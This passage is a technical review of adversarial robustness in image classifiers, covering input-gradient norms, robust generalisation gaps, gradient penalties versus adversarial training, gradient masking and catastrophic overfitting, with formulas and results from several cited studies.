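- In a random-features model with noisy labels and a typical activation such as tanh, the sensitivity grows at least as fast as N^(1/6), however many neurons the model has. The theorem requires N to be smaller than about d^(3/2).
- In a neural-tangent model with an even activation (one that treats t and −t alike), the sensitivity is at most about √(N/m), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of neurons. It therefore stays bounded if there are enough neurons for the number of examples.

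The first result comes from fitting the noise in the labels. The gradient at z is a matrix A(z) multiplied by the vector of training labels. If the label noise has standard deviation s, the sensitivity is, with high probability, at least (s/2)‖z‖₂‖A(z)‖_F, where ‖A(z)‖_F is the Frobenius norm of A(z). Most of the proof shows that the Frobenius norm stays large as the number of neurons grows.

The two theorems differ in the activation as well as the model, and simulations suggest that the activation matters more. Using Gaussian inputs with 1,000 coordinates, Bombari and colleagues found that as they added neurons, the sensitivity of both models kept falling with the activation t² but levelled off with tanh. In the neural-tangent model, the sensitivity with tanh levelled off at about ten times the values for t². The difference between the activations also appeared on pairs of classes from MNIST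 and CIFAR-10, so this conclusion also holds for images.

The result for random features is consistent with Dohmatob and Bietti's finding that such models with quadratic activations are no steeper than their target. Dohmatob and Bietti assumed unlimited, noiseless data, while Bombari and colleagues' lower bound depends on a limited number of noisy labels.

Exact formulas depend more on the Gaussian assumption than comparisons of this kind do, although some are easy to correct. If B is symmetric and the inputs have mean zero, the Dirichlet energy of f(x) = xᵀBx is 4·tr(B²Σ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. For example, the score x₁² has energy 4 under standard Gaussian inputs, but 1,228 if the data have variance 307 along x₁.

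The relation between energy and variance, which made error and energy add up to 1, depends on more than the covariance of the inputs. Suppose each coordinate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The covariance matrix is then the same as for standard Gaussian inputs, and the energy of x₁² is still 4, but its variance falls from 2 to 0 because x₁² always equals 1.

For trained deep networks, the average gradient norm usually has no exact formula even under Gaussian inputs, so switching to real data doesn't sacrifice one. Computing the average on held-out images also takes no more compute than on Gaussian noise.

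## Whether the gradient norm tracks the gap between training and test robustness

The first-order argument concerns the adversarial gap, which enters the robust generalisation gap only as a difference between test and training data:

robust generalisation gap = clean generalisation gap + (adversarial gap on test data − adversarial gap on training data)

The clean generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error without any attack, and the robust gap is the same difference under attack. If we measure both gaps in loss, the robust gap minus the clean gap is, for small attacks, about ε times the difference between the average loss-gradient norm on test data and the average on training data. If the two averages are equal, they cancel, however large they are. Because the training average is subtracted, a low value on the training data makes the robust gap larger, other things being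 equal.

Suppose a two-class network's score gradient has dual norm 7 at every input, and the network is 80% sure of the correct class on test inputs and 85% sure on training inputs. The loss gradient then has norm 1.4 on test inputs and 1.05 on training inputs, and an attack with budget 0.1 adds 0.035 to the gap. If the network then memorises the training inputs, becoming 99% sure on them with no change on test inputs, the training norm falls by a factor of 15, to 0.07, but the amount the attack adds to the gap grows almost fourfold, to 0.133.

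### Input sensitivity and ordinary generalisation

Researchers first linked input sensitivity to the clean gap. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) hypothesised that a network sensitive to small input changes will do worse on test data. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector, and the slope of a ReLU network at any input can't exceed the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms. Penalising these norms therefore limits the slope at unseen test inputs too.

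Yoshida and Miyato compared the spectral penalty with ordinary training, weight decay and one-step adversarial training, using four combinations of network and dataset and two batch sizes. The penalty gave the smallest clean gap in five of the eight comparisons. In the most favourable one, on CIFAR-100, it cut the gap from 23.5 to 5.1 percentage points and raised test accuracy from 63.9% to 69.7%. Adversarial training with small batches gave a larger clean gap than ordinary training in three of the four combinations. This fits their view that insensitivity at the training inputs needn't carry over to test inputs. But a penalty on weights changes much more than the gradient norm, so the experiment doesn't isolate the norm's effect.

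### A comparison of 1,344 networks

The largest test of the link with the robust gap is the one by Kim and colleagues. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in every combination of the following settings:

- three architectures (ResNet-18 and two wider residual networks);
- ordinary training or one of three adversarial methods (standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART);
- 1 or 10 attack steps during adversarial training;
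- plain SGD or adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the weights during training to favour flat minima;
- batches of 32, 64, 128 or 256 images;
- with or without data augmentation, extra data and early stopping.

Under ten-step PGD with a max-norm budget of 8/255, the gaps ranged from 0 to about 70 percentage points.

They computed the candidate predictors on the whole training set. Their gradient measure is the average L2 norm of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, computed once on clean training images and once on attacked ones. It differs from the proxy in using the loss instead of the score, images instead of Gaussian noise, and the L2 norm instead of L1, which is the dual of the max norm.

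They compared rankings using Kendall's τ. Each pair of networks scores 1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and τ is the average score. If the heuristic extended to this gap, τ would be positive for the gradient norm. On clean images, it was −0.42, so the network with larger gradients had the smaller gap in about 71% of pairs.

The table compares the gradient norm with some other measures. The middle column covers only networks whose average cross-entropy on attacked training images was at most 1.5, which excludes those that fail badly under attack.

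| Measure on training images | τ with gap, all networks | τ with gap, low attacked loss | τ with test accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, clean images | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.17 |
| Gradient norm, attacked images | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Cross-entropy, attacked images | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.58 |
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
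| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability given to any wrong class. The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when all its weights are squared and every input is set to 1.

Networks with larger gradient norms tended to have lower test accuracy under attack, as the heuristic predicts. But the correlation was weak, at −0.17, which means that the network with the larger norm was less accurate in only 58% or 59% of pairs. The gradient norm on attacked images correlated more strongly with test accuracy under attack, at −0.38, and the cross-entropy on attacked images more strongly still.

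In the cross-entropy row, networks that fitted the attacked training images more closely had larger gaps but also tended to be more accurate on attacked test images, so a small gap is a doubtful goal.

### Why the sign is negative

The minus sign in front of the training average probably explains this. A network that has memorised the attacked training images is usually also very confident on the clean ones, which shrinks its loss gradients on them, while its test errors keep the gap wide. Early stopping prevents some of this memorisation. When Kim and colleagues compared networks that differed only in early stopping, the average τ was −0.50.

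Ordinary networks weaken the pattern. They can have small loss gradients at clean training images because they fit those images so well, and their gaps are small because they fail under attack on training and test images alike. This would explain why τ strengthens from −0.42 to −0.63 when networks with a high loss under attack are excluded.

The average τ for the gradient norm was negative whichever setting was fixed or varied. It was between −0.31 and −0.45 when one setting was fixed and the others varied, and between −0.29 and −0.62 when only one setting varied, though in the second case the standard deviations were large. Kim and colleagues take such deviations, which all the measures share, as a sign that none can estimate the gap perfectly. But part of the spread is unavoidable, because τ can only be 1 or −1 when two networks differ only in using 1 or 10 attack steps. A mean of −0.62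 then gives a standard deviation of 0.78, which is the value reported.

### Comparing networks that fit equally well

If the gradient norm tracked the gap only because both depend on how well a network fits its training data, the link should vanish among networks that fit equally well. To test this, Kim and colleagues grouped the networks into bins 0.1 wide by their cross-entropy on attacked training images and computed τ within each bin. The gradient norm had the strongest average τ of all the measures, at −0.35. The next strongest was 0.25 in absolute value, and binning reduced τ for the probability margin on attacked images from 0.79 to 0.13.

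The control is good but imperfect, since cross-entropy itself still had a τ of −0.12 within the bins. Cross-entropy on clean images had a τ of only 0.03 within the bins, so differences in clean fit don't obviously explain the remaining correlation.

The gradient norm adds something to a prediction as well. Among the networks with low attacked loss, the best linear formula was

predicted gap = 57.3 − 514 × gradient norm − 23.9 × attacked cross-entropy

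with the gap in percentage points. At a fixed cross-entropy, a gradient norm higher by 0.01 lowers the predicted gap by about 5 points. The formula's predictions had a τ of 0.81 with the actual gaps, compared with 0.76 for cross-entropy alone. When they fitted the formula on four fifths of the networks and tested it on the rest, adding the gradient norm raised the average τ from 0.72 to 0.77. That is a real but modest gain over a number that anyone doing adversarial training already has.

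Kim and colleagues also examined more than 100 networks from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and report that the gradient norm predicted the gap reliably on all three datasets. They could not control for training settings such as early stopping, which RobustBench often doesn't record. They also recalculated the gap with AutoAttack for 30 of the CIFAR-10 networks. With two exceptions, it was almost a linear function of the PGD gap, so the choice of attack probably matters little for most networks.

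Correlations across networks can't show how changing a given network's gradient norm would affect that network. Extra data or longer training can alter both the gradients and the gap without either causing the other. The coefficients also depend on which networks are compared. A seventh of these 1,344 had ordinary training, and a different share would have given a different τ.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their finding that the input-gradient norm is a valuable regulariser. Their data don't support this if the aim is a smaller gap, because a gradient penalty lowers the norm, and the networks with lower norms had larger gaps. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one can't simply say a lower norm is better.

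### A bound that grows with the Jacobian

Theory seems to point the other way. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, derive an upper bound on a robust generalisation gap that shrinks as the gradients do. For max-norm attacks, they replace the loss under attack with a surrogate,

ℓ(f(x), y) + λε‖J(x)‖₁,₁

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the class scores, ‖J(x)‖₁,₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and λ is an adjustable constant. No derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a score exceeds 1 in size. With λ = 1, the surrogate is therefore at least as large as the first-order estimate of the attacked loss.

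They use Rademacher complexity to bound the difference between the surrogate's average on the population and its average on n training examples. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the training inputs. A class that can match any labels could fit the training data without learning anything that carries over to new data.

The Jacobian enters because a ReLU network without constant terms satisfies f(x) = J(x)x. Small Jacobians therefore keep the outputs small, which limits how much the loss can vary within the class. Let r be the largest average of ‖J(x)‖₁,₁ over the training inputs that the class allows, R the largest absolute value of an input coordinate, and P the number of weights. Up to logarithmic factors, and apart from a term for the confidence level, the bound is

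gap in surrogate loss ≤ 24·r·(R + λε)·√(P/n)

Halving r roughly halves the bound, but the bound is far too large to predict an actual gap. In one experiment, Wu and Li trained a network with about 110,000 weights on 1,000 MNIST digits, and the strongest penalty reduced the Jacobian norm to 76.7. The bound on the gap is then more than 19,000, whereas guessing uniformly among ten digits gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3.

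The bound also concerns the surrogate, which ignores the curvature of the loss and may underestimate even the first-order damage if λ is small. The standard theorem requires fixing the class of functions before seeing the data, but here membership in that class depends on Jacobians at the training inputs. Wu and Li suggest choosing the largest r that could arise, but this doesn't remove the dependence.

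The part of the proof that deals with the Jacobian term has a more serious problem. Lemma 5 states that the Jacobian norm changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights, provided no neuron's input is exactly zero. This is false for ReLU networks. At the input (1, 1), the neuron max(0, x₁ − 0.999x₂) is active and its gradient has L1 norm 1.999. Changing 0.999 to 1.001 switches the neuron off, and the norm drops to 0. Another proof might yield a similar bound, but this one doesn't establish it. The bound on the clean part of the loss doesn't use the lemma.

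Even a sound upper bound would not imply that the gap falls with the gradient norm, and Wu and Li's results for L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5 show that it may not. The middle columns of the table below are calculated from their accuracies, and all gaps are in percentage points.

| Mean squared Jacobian norm | Clean gap | Adversarial gap, training | Adversarial gap, test | Robust generalisation gap |
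|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 (no penalty) | 10.5 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 12.6 |
| 10.3 | 6.7 | 0 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3.1 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 11.3 |

In the second row, the squared norm is less than a hundredth of its original value, and the adversarial gap on test data has fallen by two thirds, as the first-order argument predicts. The clean gap has also shrunk. But the robust generalisation gap is slightly larger, because the adversarial gap on the training data fell even further. For max-norm attacks, however, the robust generalisation gap shrank from 14.4 to 12.8 and then 11.0 points.

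These results don't contradict the correlations across CIFAR-10 networks. Wu and Li measured gradients of the scores, whereas Kim and colleagues measured the loss gradient on training data. A close fit shrinks the loss gradient most on that data.

### Small input gradients and sharp curvature in the weights

Late in adversarial training, accuracy under attack often declines on test data while it keeps improving on the training data. This is called robust overfitting. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, connect it with the curvature of the training loss as a function of the network's weights.

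To first order, adversarial training against L2 attacks minimises the clean loss plus ε times the average L2 norm of the loss gradient. Let g be the input gradient at one example, and let h be the rate at which g changes when the weights move in a given direction. In Xu and Zhang's formula, the example contributes

ε‖h‖₂² / ‖g‖₂

to the curvature of the loss in that direction, before averaging over examples. For the same h, a smaller input gradient means sharper curvature.

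For example, suppose g = (a, w), where w is a weight and a is a constant. The length of g is √(a² + w²), and its curvature at w = 0 is 1/a, which is 1 when a = 1 and 10 when a = 0.1.

But the formula leaves out a negative correction that Xu and Zhang treat as negligible. If g = (a + w, 0) instead, its length near w = 0 is a + w, which has no curvature, but the formula still gives 1/a. The correction cancels the whole term whenever a change in the weights makes the gradient longer or shorter without turning it. This happens for a classifier with a single score under the approximation Xu and Zhang use for well-fitted networks, because g and h are then both multiples of the score gradient. So small input gradients can occur with sharp curvature, but the derivation doesn't show that they must.

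For max-norm attacks, the penalty uses the L1 norm, whose slope changes only where a coordinate of the gradient passes through zero. The corresponding formula doesn't divide by the gradient norm, yet the main experiments use max-norm attacks. In these, Xu and Zhang trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Between the two cuts, the largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian grew about fourfold and the variance of the gradient noise about doubled. Test accuracy under attack jumped just after the first cut and then declined.

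A high learning rate limits curvature because SGD becomes unstable if an eigenvalue exceeds 2(1 + κ)/η, where η is the learning rate and κ the momentum. With κ = 0.9, the limit is 38 at the initial learning rate of 0.1, 380 after the first cut and 3,800 after the second.

To explain the decline, Xu and Zhang use a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average loss over a distribution of weights instead of the loss at one setting. One term multiplies the curvature in each direction by how much SGD makes the weights fluctuate in that direction. This term drops after each cut in the learning rate and then rises, roughly as the test error does. But it comes from averaging the training loss over these fluctuations, so it isn't itself a difference between training and test data. Also, by their formula, the fluctuations shrink in proportion as curvature grows. Well below the stability limit, the product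 therefore depends on the learning rate and the gradient noise, and hardly on curvature.

Sharpness poorly predicts the gap between training and test robustness across different networks. Kim and colleagues measured sharpness by estimating how much the attacked loss rises under a small change in the weights. Its correlation with the gap was τ = −0.22, or 0.02 among networks with low attacked loss.

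### Fitting noisy labels

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that the length of training can determine how vulnerable a very wide network becomes. They study ordinary training on a regression task in which each label is a smooth function of the input plus random noise, using the infinite-width limit described by the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If training stops at the right time, the error under attack falls as fast with the number of examples, n, as any method could achieve, apart from a term that depends on the attack budget. If training continues until the model fits every noisy label, the error under L2 attacks of size r is at least of order log(n·r^d), where d is the input dimension, so it grows without limit as n·r^d does.

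The logarithm reflects the attacker's ability to choose among noisy training points. Up to a constant factor, n·r^d training inputs lie within the attacker's reach of a typical test input. The model reproduces the noise at each of them, so the attacker can move to the one with the largest noise. The largest of k independent normal values with standard deviation s is about s√(2·log k), whose square grows like log k. Hou and colleagues plotted a network with 100,000 neurons fitted to ten points, and it had sharp peaks at the noisy ones. They also proved that the clean error of a model with narrow enough spikes can approach that of the true function while its error under attack diverges.

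This result concerns the error under attack on new inputs, and it needn't imply a large robust generalisation gap. An attacker can move a training input to a neighbour's spike as easily as a test input, so the error under attack should be large on both. The problem also wouldn't show up in the loss gradient on the training data, because under squared loss that gradient is zero wherever the fit is perfect.

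The divergence requires n·r^d to be large, which is realistic only in low dimensions. For r = 0.5 and a small colour image with 3,072 coordinates, n·r^d exceeds 1 only with more than 10⁹²⁴ training examples.

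## What happens when the gradient norm is itself minimised

A gradient penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the input-gradient norm. Training with one is closer to an experiment than comparing trained networks. If the norm captures vulnerability, reducing it should make attacks less effective. The penalties below act on the loss gradient at training images, so they test a quantity closely related to the proxy, which is the average score-gradient norm over Gaussian noise.

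### Why a penalty resembles training on attacks

Suppose each training example contributes half its loss from the clean input and half from the input after an attack v with budget ε. By the first-order argument, the attack adds about ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ to the loss, so

½[ℓ(x) + ℓ(x + v)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive this equivalence between mixed training and a penalty of weight ε/2. The ½ appears only because half of the loss comes from clean inputs, and training on attacked inputs alone gives a weight of ε. For max-norm attacks, the penalty is on the L1 norm. For L2 attacks, the penalty is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve ordinary generalisation.

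To test the equivalence, they trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using five methods, each at many strengths: L1 and L2 gradient penalties, one-step attacks in both norms, and seven-step PGD. When they plotted gradient norm, vulnerability and accuracy against strength, each penalty's curves nearly matched those of the corresponding one-step attack. All five methods gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, but a sixth, a penalty derived by Hein and Andriushchenko, did worse at high strengths.

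This is good evidence for the proxy at small budgets. The test attack's budget was only about a sixth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

### ImageNet without attacked images

For years, researchers regarded gradient penalties as a weak defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, cite seven earlier studies of them and describe the results as inconclusive or poor on large datasets. They then applied an L1 penalty to a Swin-B, a vision transformer, using only natural ImageNet images. Their training loss was

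0.8 × cross-entropy + 1.2 × ε × ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255 and the gradient measured per unit of pixel range. Relative to the cross-entropy, the penalty has weight 1.5ε, three times what the equivalence gives for a half-and-half mix. The comparison network had adversarial training with three-step PGD at the same budget, and both started from a network already trained on ordinary images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with max-norm budgets.

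| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

Increasing the penalty's weight to 1.4 and reducing the other weight to 0.6 raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The penalty recovers more than nine tenths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without training on attacked images. Each batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 37% less than the 2.94 seconds with adversarial training. The accuracy gap between the two methods grows with the attack budget, although the adversarially trained network might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255 if its training had targeted those budgets.

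The result depends heavily on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a ResNet-50, which uses ReLU, and made copies with the smooth activations GeLU and SiLU. After brief fine-tuning, they trained each version in both ways for 50 epochs:

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: attacked | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
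| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

They explain this by noting that a ReLU network's gradient jumps, so gradient descent on a penalty may not work. For example, suppose a single neuron outputs max(0, x + b), with b = −0.01. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the penalty is zero and does not push b in either direction. But an attacker who can change x by up to 0.05 can raise the output from 0 to 0.04, so adversarial training would lower b. With GeLU in place of ReLU, the slope at the same point is 0.49 and falls as b falls, so the penalty also pushes b down.

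The penalty worked for Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose networks also used ReLU. Their budget was smaller, so an attack would cross fewer of these kinks. Optimisation matters too, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that training also collapsed on smooth networks if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser didn't adapt its step sizes. The ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.9% suggests that it mostly failed to train, rather than becoming flat at the data while remaining vulnerable.

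### What the penalty changed

On ImageNet validation images, the penalty cut the average L2 norm of the loss gradient from 28.7 to 0.31. This strongly supports the idea that lowering the norm lowers vulnerability, but the penalty also cut the average largest curvature of the loss from about a million to 0.79. Some of the gain in robustness may come from the lower curvature, which extends the range over which a small gradient limits an attack.

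Adversarial training also brought the average gradient norm to 0.31, yet it gave 4.5 points more accuracy under attack. Average curvature at the images was nearly equal too, so neither average distinguishes the two networks. The difference appeared only when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved the images step by step towards their attacked versions. Very close to the original image, the penalised network had the lower loss. Further out, its gradient and curvature grew faster, and its loss overtook that of the adversarially trained network. The researchers suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to clean images.

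They also compared loss gradients at images where ten-step PGD failed with those at images where it succeeded. For an adversarially trained Swin-B, the average L1 norm was 11.0 in the first group and 75.9 in the second. The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the second group, 40.8% of the images, includes the 23.1% that the network got wrong without any attack, and loss gradients tend to be large on such images anyway.

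Training can also usefully target properties of the gradient other than its norm. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues rewarded the network for aligning its score gradients with the edges in the image, without penalising the gradient norm. Accuracy under AutoAttack reached 35.0%.

### Where the two methods stand now

Adversarial training still gives the highest accuracy under attack on ImageNet, helped by larger networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list an adversarially trained Swin-L with 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, on a sample of 1,000 images. A Swin-L has more than twice as many parameters as a Swin-B. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench, published up to 2024, and found accuracies under attack between 26% and 64%. Their clean accuracy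 was on average 8.5 points below that of ordinary networks with the same architecture, so robustness still comes with lower clean accuracy, whichever method provides it.

The penalty's main advantage is that it needs less compute, but improved one-step adversarial training now competes with it on this. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods. The best one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. One of them, LIET, took 2,605 seconds, while multi-step training with averaged weights took 7,027 seconds to reach 50.5%. The benchmark doesn't include a plain gradient-norm penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested theirs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a different training recipe. It reached 39.6% robust accuracy, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was eight points higher.

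Newer penalties have the same limit at large perturbation budgets. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the search for an attack with a penalty on a few sensitive input directions, seven out of 784 in its experiments. An epoch takes less compute than with three-step adversarial training, but according to the paper, multi-step training is substantially better at large budgets.

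### Flat at the data and steep nearby

No penalty on gradients at the training images can guarantee robustness, because a network can have zero gradient at every one of them and still be vulnerable. Suppose the training images are all more than 2ε apart, take any vulnerable score f, and let r be much smaller than ε, say a thousandth of it. Within distance r of each image, replace f by a function that is constant close to the image and joins up with f at distance r. The score at every training image stays the same, and its gradient there is now zero. The score is unchanged outside these small regions, so any perturbation with a norm between r and ε that fooled the old classifier also fools the new one.

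Averaging over held-out images would reveal the problem, because this network's gradients on those images are as large as before. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem without any penalty, with loss gradients shrinking on the training images and growing on the test images as training went on.

Measuring the gradient norm on held-out images doesn't help if the network's gradients are masked everywhere. Suppose the network rounds each pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image. Like the step function, it then has an average gradient norm of zero on any sample of images, but an attacker can still push pixels across the boundary between two levels.

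Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call it gradient masking when a defence leaves attackers without useful gradients. They distinguish three ways in which the design of a defence can cause it:

- operations such as rounding make the gradient zero, missing or wrong;
- random changes to the input or the network make each computed gradient unreliable;
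- very long computations make the gradient vanish or explode.

Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues defeated six completely and one partially. To get past a rounding step, for example, an attacker can run the network unchanged but compute the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. Athalye and colleagues concluded that multi-step adversarial training, one of the other two defences, does not mask gradients.

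Masking doesn't always make the gradient norm small; exploding gradients make it large. In either case, the norm becomes an unreliable measure of vulnerability, which it can overstate or understate.

High confidence alone can mask loss gradients. If a two-class network has a score of 120 in favour of the correct class, the probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻⁵². Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the computed loss gradient is exactly zero and an attack that follows it never changes the input. An attack that follows the gradient of the score instead avoids this problem.

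The measurements by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues include a likely case of this. Of 10,000 images, 25 withstood ten-step PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50. Those 25 had an average loss-gradient norm of 0.03, compared with about 3,000 for all the images. AutoAttack defeated the network on every one of them, although judging by the loss gradient they should have been by far the safest.

### When one-step training collapses

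By the equivalence above, adversarial training with one-step attacks should act like a gradient penalty, and at first it often does. But accuracy under PGD can then fall to almost zero within a few epochs while accuracy under the one-step attack rises. *SORA* and other papers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw it in a Swin transformer trained with one-step attacks from random starting points. At epoch 57, the network had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack and 9.8% under 100-step PGD. Training with their gradient penalty did not cause this collapse.

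The difference is that a one-step attack checks the loss only at the end of the step. Suppose that, along the attack direction, the loss rises by

4a(t/ε)(1 − t/ε)

at distance t from the image. At t = ε the rise is zero, so training on one-step attacks detects no damage. At half that distance the loss has risen by a. The slope at the image is 4a/ε, which a gradient penalty would punish severely. In this example the network has escaped the one-step attack by bending the loss, and its gradient norm is large.

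This fits the measurements in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025), where the gradient norm rose when a CIFAR-10 network collapsed. In this case the proxy would have correctly indicated the collapse, but the training loss did not.

Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to gradients that become concentrated in a few coordinates. They measure concentration with a participation ratio,

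PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

where g is the loss gradient. It equals d, the number of coordinates, if all the derivatives have the same size, and 1 if only one of them is non-zero. The cosine of the angle between g and the max-norm attack ε·sign(g) is √(PR₁/d).

Suppose 30 of 3,072 derivatives are equally large and the rest are almost zero. PR₁ is then about 30 and the cosine about 0.1. The single-step attack still moves every pixel by the full budget, so nearly all of its L2 length is in directions where the loss has almost no slope. The linear approximation has to hold over a long step nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and multi-step attacks can exploit any curvature that the single step misses.

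In their experiments, PR₁ dropped sharply as the collapse began. Their remedy replaces the max norm with an L_p norm during training and sets p separately for each image, lowering it when the gradient is concentrated. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with the ordinary one-step method had 25.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD at a budget of 4/255 but only 0.08% at 6/255. With the remedy, accuracy at 6/255 was 19.8%, compared with 17.1% for the better of two methods that add random noise.

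The remedy works, but this doesn't show that concentration causes the collapse. For the same ε, an attack with a lower p is also shorter, and shorter attacks are less likely to trigger the collapse. The observation that prompted the theory, that training on L2 attacks remained stable, has the same problem. Those attacks had a budget of 32/255, or 0.13, whereas a max-norm attack of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74, about 14 times as much.

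Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, traces catastrophic overfitting to drift in the network's weights. Pan saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during one-step training. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness, so minimising that loss does almost nothing to reverse the drift. Images with the smallest margins tended to become vulnerable first.

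Pan's solution is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on validation images drops too far. One one-step method collapsed in half of its runs without this reset. With it, no runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 50.5%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, that the network learns to recognise the one-step perturbation as a backdoor trigger. These accounts describe different aspects of the collapse and could all be partly right.

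### Telling robustness from masking

Since a low gradient norm can be a symptom of masking, only attacks can settle whether a network with small gradients is robust. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that gradients are misleading the attacker. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several related checks on their penalised Swin-B:

| Check | Sign of masking | Penalised Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger iterative attacks | Accuracy keeps falling | Doubling AutoAttack's iterations lowered it by 0.02 points |
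| Perturbations from another network | They work better than the network's own gradients | 63.6% accuracy, against 54% under its own 100-step PGD |
| Larger budgets | Accuracy levels off above zero | It fell smoothly towards zero |

AutoAttack also includes a gradient-free attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes to each image and uses only the network's outputs. It can therefore succeed even where the gradient is zero. The penalised network's 51.6% accuracy was measured with this attack included, so masking is unlikely to explain most of its robustness.

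The strength of the attack used to test a network matters more than how many warning signs are absent. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, the network had 86% accuracy under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD could easily defeat it. Adding steps does not always reveal the weakness either. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a one-step training method called SSAT had 52.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 51.5% under 50 steps, suggesting that the attack had converged, but only 38.3% under AutoAttack.

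Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of gradient masking as a sufficient test. Some defences that add random noise to the network mask their gradients without showing the expected signs. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the list might not cover every case.
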